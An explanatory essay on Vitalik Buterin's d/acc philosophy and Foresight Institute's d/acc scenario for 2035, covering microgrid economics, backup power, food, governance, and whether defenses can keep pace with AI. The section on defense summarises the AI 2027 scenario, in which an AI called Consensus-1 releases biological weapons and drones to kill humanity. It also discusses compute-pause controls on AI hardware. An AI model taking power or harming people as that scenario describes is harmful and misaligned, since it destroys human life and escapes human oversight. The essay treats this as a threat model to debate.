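# The d/acc Scenario of AI Pathways: Decentralized Defensive Acceleration to 2035

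## Buterin's d/acc and the project that made it a scenario

The d/acc scenario describes in detail a world in 2035 in which people have used artificial intelligence (AI) largely to make themselves harder to harm, without leaving control of it to a few governments or companies. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it for *AI Pathways*, an August 2025 project of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. Erkers runs the institute's Existential Hope program. The project also produced a companion scenario about Tool AI, meaning powerful systems that people direct and that have little freedom to act alone. The name d/acc and the philosophy behind it come from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, who set them out in two long essays in November 2023 and January 2025.

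### The 2023 essay

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for more technology, achieved through markets. Buterin (2023) replied a month later with *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Fortune (2023) put at 10,000 words. He agrees with Andreessen in much of it. He points out that life expectancy rose over the past century by far more than it fell during the two world wars, and argues that delaying technology by even a decade would do great harm. He thinks the US Food and Drug Administration is far too ready to delay or block drugs. On points like these he sympathizes with "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress as a whole.

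As Buterin describes the accelerationist view, danger lies behind us and utopia ahead. He agrees about the danger behind but sees several paths forward, some of them bad, and he doubts that the profit motive alone will lead people to the good ones. As evidence, he cites the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels, which improved because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund that work.

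Buterin thinks the direction of technology matters most with AI. He describes AI as a new type of mind that could overtake ours, and the possible results include human extinction and a comfortable life as the machines' pets. AI could also remove an old limit on tyranny, which is that rulers need soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse orders. With automated surveillance and robot armies, a very small group might control a whole country permanently.

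That fear applies to many safety plans as well. The month the essay appeared, the board of OpenAI tried to fire the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin took this as a warning because five people had made a momentous decision on secret information and would not explain it. He thought too many plans to save the world relied on giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping for the best. His alternative, d/acc, was a way to handle dangerous technology without first appointing someone to control it.

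The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin starts with defense. Some technologies make it easier to attack people, broadly meaning to act against their interests in ways they feel a need to respond to, and others make it easier to protect them. "Differential" means promoting technologies that favor defense and discouraging those that favor offense, an idea Buterin credits to writers in effective altruism, who call it differential technology development. "Decentralization" means that protection should not depend on large central actors, and "democracy" means that communities should be able to reach decisions without an opaque leadership.

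Buterin pairs defense with decentralization because he thinks free government survives more easily where defense is easy. The pairing is not obvious, since one could want a strong state to run strong defenses. Switzerland hands much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he thinks it has lasted partly because mountains make it hard to invade. The anarchist societies of Zomia, a highland region described by the scholar James C. Scott, kept their independence for a similar reason, while the open Eurasian steppe produced no comparable societies.

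These examples were chosen to fit the argument, and mountains are very different from software. An example from Buterin's own work supports the argument better. Gitcoin Grants is a funding scheme in the Ethereum community in which many small donations influence how a larger pool of money is distributed. When some of the biggest winners were divisive Twitter influencers, Buterin proposed letting donors pay to take money away from a project, and "lots of people hated it". He concluded that groups without a central authority are bad at dealing with harms, which is why even democratic organizations tend to leave punishment to a board. Defensive tools can spare such groups from having to decide whom to punish. Faster vaccines give a society less reason to go after people who spread a disease, and better tools for blocking and filtering give its members less reason to fight over censorship.

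Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and splits the world of atoms by scale. At the large, physical scale, he cares more about infrastructure that keeps working under stress than about missile shields, and he cites Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the war. The small scale is biological defense, where he wants a pipeline that goes from the first detection of an outbreak to open-source vaccines within a month. Local facilities could make these vaccines, and anyone could check them.

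Buterin divides defense in the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. If a hacker empties someone's digital wallet, nobody disputes who did wrong, and the remedy is cyber defense. One of his examples of cyber defense is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let the holder of a digital passport prove their citizenship without revealing who they are. Disputes over what is true are harder, because each side sees the other as the attacker. Buterin calls protection in these disputes information defense, and his model is Community Notes, the Twitter feature that adds a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

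Buterin admits that some technologies do not fit the scheme neatly. Nuclear weapons favor offense, but nuclear power favors neither offense nor defense. Pol.is, a program that finds points of agreement between groups that otherwise disagree, does not really defend anybody, and he concedes that critics could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning" such tools into the category.

A larger gap is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Buterin considers two common plans and trusts neither. The first is for an international consortium to build it before anyone else, which would put the consortium well on the way to being a world government. In small online polls he ran, a majority preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly for a company, government or multinational body in all nine cases. The second plan is to spread many AIs among many owners so that none dominates.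 This resembles d/acc, but he worries that the balance would be unstable. Ethereum needed deliberate effort to reduce the share of Prysm, the leading program for running its network, from above 70% to under 45%, and an AI that improves itself could pull ahead much faster. Buterin leans toward tools that extend human thinking, followed by brain-computer interfaces and eventually some merger of people and machines.

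### A pandemic in 2042 and a brake for emergencies

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, explains the idea with a short story. The year is 2042 and a new virus may have reached the reader's city. Early detection stopped the last two potential pandemics completely, but this time betting odds on prediction markets imply a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Scientists identified the virus's sequence only yesterday. Pocket air testers already have a software update that lets them detect it from a single breath, or from 15 minutes of a room's air, and open instructions for making a vaccine should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing and rely on filtered air. The reader has an immune condition, so their AI assistant, which runs on their own device, recommends only the safest venues. It uses readings from thousands of other people's sensors, and cryptography protects those people's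 identities.

Two months later the outbreak is over. About 60% of people followed a basic protocol of putting on a mask when the tester beeped and staying home after a positive test. Filtration had already slowed the virus, so this was enough to push the transmission rate below 1. Simulations suggest that twenty years earlier, the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

The vignette shows the kind of d/acc world Buterin wants. Nobody issues an order, and AI has a modest role as one person's adviser. The vignette is also an easy test of d/acc. The virus appears to be natural, so no intelligent opponent has designed it to evade the testers, and the vignette leaves out who paid for all the filters.

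In the essay, Buterin also clarifies the definition by considering what happens when each element is missing. Decentralized acceleration with no preference for defense leaves the world under constant threat of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who never steps down. Centralized defense assumes that the center is safe, but he thinks the center is often the source of the risk. For example, he blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Decentralized defense without acceleration amounts to slowing down, which cannot last outside a totalitarian world because whoever cheats most gets ahead.

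The criticism of the first essay that Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might be three years away, and superintelligence three years beyond that. In that case, critics argued, nobody has time to build all these defenses, so someone must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin concedes that he had offered no specific strategy for doing so. In the second essay, he tries to say what regulation he would support if the risk is high and the deadline is perhaps five years away.

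Buterin first gives reasons to be cautious about AI regulation. SB-1047, a California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a model comparable to the leading ones for $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI. He therefore prefers liability, which lets victims sue whoever causes the damage, because such a general rule does not depend on the technology of a particular year.

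Buterin thinks liability should fall first on users, because they decide what an AI does and holding them liable would push developers to build systems that stay under human control. But some users can't be identified or have no money, so he would extend liability to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and to developers, who build it. His most distinctive suggestion is to make equipment owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment in the course of causing catastrophic harm. Every data center and biology laboratory would then have a financial reason to be hard to break into.

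Buterin would turn to the other measure only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the computing power available worldwide by roughly 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical period. Governments could prepare by requiring owners to register AI hardware and by verifying its location. A more elaborate design would put a trusted chip in every industrial-scale AI machine. The machine would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all provided signatures every week. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so the bodies would have to authorize all the machines or none, and no state could quietly exempt its army. The scheme would not cover consumer hardware.

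Buterin's proposal would let any one of three institutions halt most of the world's large-scale AI, which is a lot of central power for a philosophy that starts from distrust of it. He defends the design on the grounds that the institutions could stop the machines but not direct them, and would have to treat everyone alike. He contrasts this with proposals for the United States to win a decisive lead and then force limits on China.

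Buterin calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps". He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. The delay is worth having only if people use it to build cyber, biological and information defenses, so the emergency measures cannot replace the original program.

He has since grown more pessimistic about slowing AI. In November 2026, Dobler (2026) reported in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* that Buterin considers it hopeless and fears a kind of safety that serves only a few. A month later, Buterin was arguing against "Plan C", under which a supposedly safe company would seek a decisive lead over its rivals. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he wants open access to models, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

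### How Petrini and Erkers built the scenario

In November 2024 there was a one-day d/acc summit at Devcon, the Ethereum conference, where Buterin gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024). By the start of 2025 d/acc had a definition, a long list of technologies and a following, but no detailed picture of a society that ran on it. Foresight Institute gave this as the reason for the project when it announced the scenarios on the Effective Altruism Forum. It said d/acc was gaining attention but had often stayed abstract, partly because its supporters mean it to be plural. It also said that most public discussion of AI's future concentrates on a few trajectories, often involving AGI, short timelines or centralized control. People often mention Tool AI and d/acc as other possibilities but rarely explore them in practical detail, so Petrini and Erkers chose those two for the scenarios.

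They worked from interviews with experts and then put the written reports through multiple rounds of feedback. Foresight Institute names 13 contributors to the d/acc scenario, including Buterin, who took part in the interviews and feedback but is not an author. The institute says that the scenarios combine many perspectives and that readers should not take them as the endorsement or official position of anyone on the list. This caveat matters because Buterin's name comes first in the publicity and d/acc is his idea. The list does not show which contributor argued for what, and it does not justify calling this "Buterin's scenario".

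The other people named build the kinds of things the scenario describes, so they could presumably tell Petrini and Erkers a lot about how such things work, but they were less likely to say that the whole approach fails. Glen Weyl leads a school of thought, Plurality, that Buterin had already described as compatible with d/acc. Kevin Owocki comes from Gitcoin, whose funding rounds Buterin advised. Soham Sankaran comes from PopVax, a vaccine developer that has received money from Balvi, the biological defense fund that grew out of a 2021 cryptocurrency windfall. Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson belong to the Foresight Institute itself.

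In a short notice on the forum LessWrong, Foresight Institute offered the scenarios to outsiders as starting points for critique and stress-testing, "not predictions or endorsements". Each is meant to be plausible under certain conditions, but not necessarily likely. The institute suggests that policymakers use the scenarios to check how a proposal would fare in different worlds, and that researchers and funders look for neglected problems in them. With the forecasting site Metaculus, it also published questions about milestones that would show one of the futures coming true, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents the two scenarios as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI".

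### What the scenario keeps and what it changes

The scenario keeps all four of Buterin's d's. On the project's home page, Foresight Institute defines d/acc as "decentralized, democratic, defensive, and differential acceleration", though a shorter gloss on the same page drops "differential", the only one of the four words that implies some technologies should wait. Foresight also changes the emphasis. Buterin begins with protection and introduces tools for collective decisions late, with an apology, while Foresight's summary describes coordination technologies as driving progress in science, governance and infrastructure, with resilience as an accompanying benefit.

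Petrini and Erkers add an account of how such a world funds itself. Buterin had warned that a system with few central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", and he proposed better ways of funding public goods. In passages of the scenario that a reader quoted under the Foresight Institute announcement, the successful energy projects support themselves by selling services to the main electricity grid. In the same passages, rich communities can afford several days of backup power but poor ones cannot, an inequality absent from Buterin's 2042 story. The scenario's world arrives by 2035, seven years before the pandemic in Buterin's story.

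Foresight's summaries of the d/acc future contain nothing about liability, a limit on computing, or the merger with machines that Buterin expected superintelligence to lead to. Those were his answers for a world in which AI advances faster than everything else. As Foresight describes it, the scenario develops the part of his thinking that needs time to work, so it depends heavily on having enough time.

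## The world the scenario describes for 2035

In Petrini and Erkers's scenario, the d/acc world develops over about ten years. By 2035, according to Foresight Institute's summary, people coordinate from the bottom up, use infrastructure that protects their privacy, and build systems to withstand shocks. Electricity is the clearest example of how this is supposed to happen.

A reader's comment under Foresight Institute's announcement quotes several passages from the scenario. In them, the change starts when technology gets cheaper and people who own small energy systems find new ways to earn money from them. They sell services to the main grid, trade power with their neighbors and collect carbon credits. The passages also mention micro-reactors, which are very small nuclear power plants. Distributed energy becomes "profitable rather than just environmentally beneficial", and the income pays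 for more of it, which spreads resilience.

For small producers to sell power to the main grid, hardware has to be cheap, grid operators have to be willing to buy from them, and regulators have to allow it. Regulators wrote many of the current rules for large power plants and long-distance lines, and those rules may not suit a microgrid (a local network that can disconnect from the main grid and keep running) that serves several customers. The scenario's decentralized world also depends on the main grid surviving as a buyer.

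Ten years is a short time to change a power grid. Much of Britain's network dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when engineers designed it to carry electricity one way from big coal-fired stations, according to *Britain cannot afford a postcode lottery in energy resilience*, an LCEF blog post about rural power cuts. But the change Petrini and Erkers imagine had already begun when they wrote. *AI-Driven Sustainability and Resiliency in Grid-of-Microgrids* (Shadmand, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift over the past couple of decades from a centralized grid toward a network of microgrids. The scenario requires this trend to speed up a good deal, but it doesn't require a new invention.

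### Microgrids that sell to the grid

The scenario's microgrids combine solar panels with batteries and normally stay connected to the main grid because their customers are on it. They have three main sources of income. The first is arbitrage, which means charging batteries when electricity is cheap, perhaps at midday when the sun is strong, and discharging them in the evening when it is expensive. The second is stabilization. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, so grid operators pay for batteries to absorb or release power at short notice. The third is demand response, in which operators pay customers to use less electricity at busy times.

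When the main grid fails, a controller detects the failure and opens a switch that disconnects the microgrid. The inverter, which turns a battery's direct current into alternating current, then has to set the voltage and frequency in place of the main grid. If power is short, the controller turns off the least important equipment. Once the main grid is back, the controller synchronizes the two networks and closes the switch. Ordinary rooftop solar panels can't do this. They shut down in a blackout to avoid sending current into lines that crews are repairing, so a community that wants backup has to buy extra equipment.

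The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) distinguishes reliability, which means making failures less likely, from resilience, which means limiting their consequences. Islanding provides resilience. It can keep a clinic's refrigerators running after a storm brings down a power line, but it doesn't make the line less likely to fail.

In the scenario, people learn from experience to stay connected, since the projects that did best were not the ones that tried to go "off-grid". The commenter fully agrees. On this point, the scenario is less romantic than many people would expect of a decentralized future.

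In the scenario, AI decides minute by minute which batteries should charge and which should sell power. The software predicts demand and moves loads between the central grid, community batteries and fleets of electric vehicles. On a hot afternoon, for example, it might forecast a shortage at seven in the evening, fill the batteries by five, and delay charging the cars until after midnight. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Microgrid Applications* calls such methods "foundational" to how microgrids will operate and grow. This is forecasting and scheduling, so it doesn't require AGI. But software that controls thousands of batteries is an attractive target, and its defenders would have to keep up with attackers who also have AI.

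The commenter is enthusiastic about using vehicles this way, with good reason. A car with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery holds about as much electricity as an average American home uses in two days, and the owner has already paid for the battery to drive the car. But a family may need the car during the emergency, perhaps to leave.

The commenter, who has done some research on micro-reactors, is more doubtful about them. They could make sense in isolated places such as parts of Alaska, where people ship in diesel, but the commenter expects them to struggle to compete with bulk power from the grid. A small reactor spreads its staffing, security and licensing costs over far less electricity than a large one. This objection affects only micro-reactors, not the rest of the scenario's energy system.

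### A four-hour outage and a three-day outage

In the scenario, communities keep local "energy buffers", such as charged batteries or hydrogen made with renewable electricity. These work somewhat like national oil reserves, but they also earn money from the grid in normal times. A more serious objection from the commenter is that batteries are at present "prohibitively expensive for days worth of storage".

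The cost of backing up a home with batteries depends heavily on how long an outage they must cover. An average American home uses about 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, or 1.25 an hour. At that rate, it needs 5 kilowatt-hours of storage for a four-hour outage and 90, or 18 times as much, for a three-day outage. At an assumed round price of $1,000 per kilowatt-hour, including installation, four hours of backup would cost $5,000 and three days would cost $90,000. If batteries became 75% cheaper, the three-day system would still cost $22,500.

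A careful household can manage with a much smaller battery if it runs only a refrigerator, some lights, phones and an internet router. It might use 6 kilowatt-hours a day, so three days would take 18 kilowatt-hours and cost $18,000. Solar panels also help because they recharge the battery each day, but they help least in winter, when days are short and a storm may cover them with snow.

Long outages are also rare. Storm Arwen cut off power to about one million British customers, and according to LCEF, around 40,000 of them (4%) waited more than three days to get it back. Even in that severe storm, a three-day battery would have been far larger than most affected households needed.

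The idea that resilience pays for itself has a problem, because a battery earns money from arbitrage by selling energy that the household might need in an emergency. If the household with the 90-kilowatt-hour battery sells 60 kilowatt-hours at seven in the evening, when prices are high, and a storm brings down the line at eight, it has one day of power left. To be sure of three days, it would have to keep all 90 in reserve every evening, and then it would have nothing to sell.

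If a kilowatt-hour of capacity charges and discharges once a day and earns 20 cents each time, it brings in $73 a year and recovers its $1,000 cost in about 14 years. A kilowatt-hour held in reserve for a three-day outage earns nothing from these sales.

There are partial ways around this. Some stabilization services pay mainly for readiness and draw little energy, so an operator can earn some money from a nearly full battery. That battery can't provide the whole service, because it has little room to absorb surplus power. An operator can also stop selling and charge the battery when forecasters predict a storm, which works for hurricanes but not for a sudden fault.

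The market can probably pay for the first few hours of backup, because a battery bought to trade electricity can supply them at almost no extra cost if it isn't empty when the power fails. Somebody has to pay for the second and third days separately, as insurance. The passages on storage don't distinguish between these two kinds of backup when they describe buffers that earn revenue and protect critical infrastructure at the same time.

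The commenter suggests cheaper ways to store several days of electricity. At large scale, operators can compress air or pump water uphill and release it through turbines later. Systems that liquefy air may have reasonable costs at a smaller scale. How much the large systems help depends on what has failed. In Texas in February 2021, cold weather knocked out power plants and their fuel supply, and a large store of energy on the main grid would have been valuable. But if a storm breaks a rural line, energy stored on the main grid can't reach the village at the end of it, so the village needs its own supply.

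### The communities that can't afford backup

Petrini and Erkers admit that unequal access to backup power creates a divide between the "resilient" and the "brittle". The commenter finds this reasonable, and it also follows from the battery arithmetic. If buyers have to pay for their own backup power during a long outage, those who can afford it will be protected.

A similar divide already exists. The Texas outage hit more than 4.5 million customers, and *A Review of Community-Centric Power Systems Resilience Assessment and Enhancement Strategies* (2025) notes that low-income households suffered disproportionately. In Britain, remote areas have more faults than towns and wait longer for repairs.

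After Hurricanes Harvey and Maria, American policymakers often called for a more resilient energy system. Baker (2019) argues in *Anti-Resilience* that making the system resilient can in many cases reinforce structural inequality and leave vulnerable people worse off. In the scenario, by contrast, the poor merely fail to share in the improvement.

The scenario's microgrids could have that effect through electricity bills. The cost of maintaining poles and wires stays much the same when a rich neighborhood starts producing its own power, so if that neighborhood pays less toward them, everyone else pays more. Its residents also have less reason to press for grid repairs, because they no longer notice the failures. But a microgrid that sells power during the evening peak can lower prices for everyone. Which effect is larger would depend on how regulators set the charges.

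Public money could narrow the gap at moderate cost, for example by funding resilience hubs, which are community buildings where people can find power and supplies in an emergency. A 90 kilowatt-hour battery, enough to power one house comfortably for three days, could instead charge more than 4,000 phones or keep medicines cold for a whole district. A town that installed one would be paying for protection because its residents need it, which is a more traditional reason than the one the scenario relies on.

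### Food and scientific careers

The scenario proposes local container farms and seed co-ops. A container farm grows crops inside something like a shipping container, usually on stacked shelves under electric lamps. In a seed co-op, members save and share seed so they don't depend on a distant supplier. Both are meant to supplement large-scale agriculture and guarantee a baseline of food security.

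Even this modest role is hard for a container farm. The commenter points out that growing food under artificial light is very inefficient and expensive. An adult needs about 2,000 kilocalories a day, or 2.3 kilowatt-hours. Lamps lose some of their electricity as heat, plants capture only a small share of the light, and much of each plant is inedible. If 3% of the electricity ended up as food energy, which is a generous assumption, feeding one person would take 77 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, more than twice what the average American home uses.

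This is why such farms mostly grow salad greens and herbs, which can be profitable because they are expensive by weight. But these crops contain few calories, so they do little for food security, and the farm would need the most electricity just as the community's batteries were running down. The seed co-op is a better option because it is cheap, keeps working in a blackout, and protects against the loss of a supplier, although the harvest comes months later. A community worried about the first weeks of a crisis would do better to store grain, although stored grain earns no income.

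In the scenario, researchers in 2035 combine traditional academic work with open-source contributions, commercial applications and "prediction market validation". Because they would still have other work if they lost a grant, they can take more risks and depend less on any one institution.

Suppose a laboratory reports that a compound slows a disease, and a prediction market opens on whether an independent team will get the same result. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if it does. If the price is 40 cents, the traders think the chance is about 40%. A scientist who knows the methods well and trusts the finding can buy at 40 cents and make 60 cents if it is confirmed. The price gives everyone else an early signal of which results to rely on, and the scientist earns money for good judgment without publishing a paper. Buterin also counts prediction markets among the tools of d/acc.

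The commenter thinks some scientists would want such a career but most would prefer to specialize. That seems right, since running a company and writing a grant application require different skills and compete for time. The scenario could still work if specialists collaborated, with one person maintaining the software and another handling the commercial side. Science as a whole would then rely less on universities, but each specialist would still depend on a single job.

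The income is also uncertain. In a prediction market, one trader's gain is another's loss, so scientists as a group can profit only if outsiders lose money or a sponsor subsidizes the trading. Open-source work often pays nothing directly. A career spread over all four tracks may earn income from only two of them, and a foundation or government would have to fund the others.

### Governance and privacy

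Even a small shared system raises political questions. Forty households that own a battery together might find, on the third day of an outage, that it has only enough power left for ten of them. They could sell the power to the highest bidders, divide it equally, or give it to a neighbor whose medical equipment needs electricity. The load-balancing software can carry out any of these rules, but the households have to choose one, preferably before an outage.

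Local decisions are attractive when few people trust national ones. A Big Think article on d/acc in general cites a 2025 Pew survey in which only 17% of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 73% in 1958.

A local system can be hard to run even when trust in the center is low. The same article raises the questions of who repairs a distributed system when it breaks, who pays for maintenance, and who may step in when a local risk becomes a general one. Its example of a democratic technology is the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose developers work under public rules that anyone can contest. A programmer who dislikes the result can copy the code and start a separate version. The forty households share one battery, so the losing side in their dispute has no such option.

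Contributors to the scenario also disagree about its guiding principle. One of them, Glen Weyl, told Big Think that the "defensive" framing doesn't really cohere, asking, "Defensive of who, from what?" A neighborhood that disconnects its microgrid during a regional shortage protects itself but also withdraws power that a hospital elsewhere may have been counting on.

The software needs data that could compromise residents' privacy, because a detailed record of a home's electricity use shows when they get up, go out and go to bed. With a zero-knowledge proof, a household could show that it had cut its consumption by the agreed amount without revealing its hourly record. The same kind of proof would let each resident vote once on the battery rules without giving a name.

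The proof can show that someone did the calculation correctly, but it can't show that the meter's readings were accurate. For that, the meter needs something like the trusted chips Big Think describes for phones, which stay secure even if a hacker takes over the rest of the device. Thousands of neighborhoods might end up trusting the same few factories to make those chips.

AI increases both the possible benefits and the possible harms most in science. Big Think gives the example of RFdiffusion, an AI tool that makes designing proteins much easier and cheaper. With such tools, small laboratories can work on vaccines and genetic diseases they could not afford to study before, which is the sort of independent research hoped for in the scenario. The same tools could also help a small group, or one determined person, design a pathogen.

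## Whether defense can keep pace with AI

A protein-design tool that helps both vaccine makers and attackers makes the world safer only if the vaccine makers gain more from it. This depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources needed to cause harm with a technology to those needed to prevent or limit that harm. The balance differs from one threat to another, and AI can move it either way. Because an attacker needs only one flaw in a program, its developers have to fix them all. But the developers see the code first, so a cheap and thorough AI tool for finding flaws could let them remove the flaws before release.

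Neither Buterin nor Foresight Institute's summaries of the scenario set out a formal argument that a d/acc world would be safe. A reconstruction from their claims needs four premises:

1. Workable defenses exist against the main threats.
2. People deploy these defenses as fast as attacks improve.
3. They can do so without a central authority that watches everyone.
4. No single actor or AI system pulls decisively ahead.

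The argument depends on all four conditions, which are hard to satisfy together. Spreading AI widely makes it less likely that anyone pulls ahead, but it also gives more people the means to attack.

### Defenses against disease, hacking and persuasion

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. It waits until almost everyone is infected, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

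Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that only one side in the AI 2027 scenario gets the new technology. In the scenario, people cure cancer and aging by 2029 but have hardly improved their defenses against germs. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

Against an engineered virus, he proposes much the same protections as in his 2042 story and estimates the effect of each. He guesses that filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut transmission fourfold, rapid tests threefold, and a modest boost to airway immunity 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. That would stop even measles from spreading, since a person with measles infects roughly 15 others where nobody is immune.

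The calculation assumes that almost everyone takes part. If only half of the places where people catch measles had clean air, the fourfold reduction would shrink to 1.6-fold. The total reduction would then be about sevenfold, and each case would still lead to two more.

Buterin also expects the balance in software to eventually favor defense strongly, because developers will run openly available flaw-finding AI on every version before they release it. Many security professionals think the best anyone can do is patch flaws quickly as they turn up. Buterin expects flaws to survive in unimportant programs and wherever it is hard to specify what people want, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He seems too confident about those systems. It can be very hard to specify what a power grid's controller should do in an emergency, and an attacker can exploit a mistake in the specification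 even if the code follows it correctly.

He wants each person to have a local AI that is loyal to them and checks what they read, so that they can resist persuasion. Politicians, civil servants and key company staff could get one first if there isn't time to equip everyone.

Buterin admits that his biological defenses don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might not recognize). He thinks neither could produce the sudden, clean victory in AI 2027 and that defenses against them are easier to envision, but he doesn't describe any.

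An attacker can choose whichever kind of attack has no defense. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armor is better where it exists. But he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. Buterin answers that defenses don't have to be complete. If an attack would probably fail at least in part, an AI that already holds a powerful position may decide not to risk it. This kind of deterrence would do little to stop a terrorist who expects to die anyway.

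Buterin also concedes that deploying many of his countermeasures soon would be unrealistic in today's world. His reply shows that AI 2027 gives its attacker an unfair advantage but leaves open whether real defenders would use the technology in time.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, doubts that defense will keep pace with AI. In a comment under Kokotajlo's post, he asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid, governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous.

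Software should be one of the easiest places for defenders to keep up, since a fix needs no factory and copying it costs almost nothing. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its strongest models to find flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the project had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2. Anthropic's public ledger contained 5,276 entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. Of these, 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers and were still open, and only 217 were marked "fixed".

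That is about 4% of the flaws reported, but it understates the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the count with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had published fixes for 629 flaws, or about 12%, whether or not they had answered the report. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck, the firm behind the critical count, sells vulnerability data.

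The delay comes largely from people having to check what the AI finds. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Many reports are also wrong. According to Poireault, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. A maintainer has to read all 34, while an attacker can try them automatically and keep whatever works.

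Attackers seem to have used few of these flaws so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 publicly cataloged vulnerabilities to Anthropic and identifies only two that attackers have exploited. This is reassuring about the published flaws but provides little evidence about those still waiting for a fix.

Large companies appear to be doing better than volunteers. In an update on Glasswing, Anthropic said Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An internal issue may be much smaller than a flaw in a public library, so the totals aren't directly comparable. But a company can order its staff to fix its own code,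 while an open-source project often has to wait until a volunteer has time. The neighborhood cooperatives in the d/acc scenario would be more like the open-source project, so the decentralization central to d/acc could slow down fixes.

Defenders are also getting less time to fix flaws. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the maintainer a private period to fix it before they publish. From January 2027, Anthropic will cut this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, someone using another model is increasingly likely to find it too. The company admits that operators of critical infrastructure can't always finish repairs that fast, so it will agree on separate deadlines with them, and a microgrid operator might well need one.

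New AI products add security flaws of their own. The firm Alt Security found dozens in software that connects AI assistants to other computer systems. Many of those it disclosed privately still had no fix, according to Matthews (2026) in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*.

### Proofs instead of patches

Developers could avoid the race to patch a given kind of flaw by proving mathematically that their code has none. Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of such a proof, used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

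Engineers often look for bugs by feeding a library many varied inputs and watching for a crash, but they can never test every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that 239 test programs will not crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux.

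This supports Buterin's view of where software security is heading, because attackers often rely on memory errors and AI has made it much cheaper to rule them out. But a program without memory errors can still send a password to the wrong person, and the proofs cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use. Such proofs are becoming less limited by the choice of chip. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof for a whole program on x86, a type of chip that is harder to model but far more widely used.

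A less ambitious remedy is to delete code that attackers could reach. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports that Claude flagged 493 issues of this kind in 25 open-source projects, and that the security researcher Halvar Flake calls such reduction "the one thing that reliably works".

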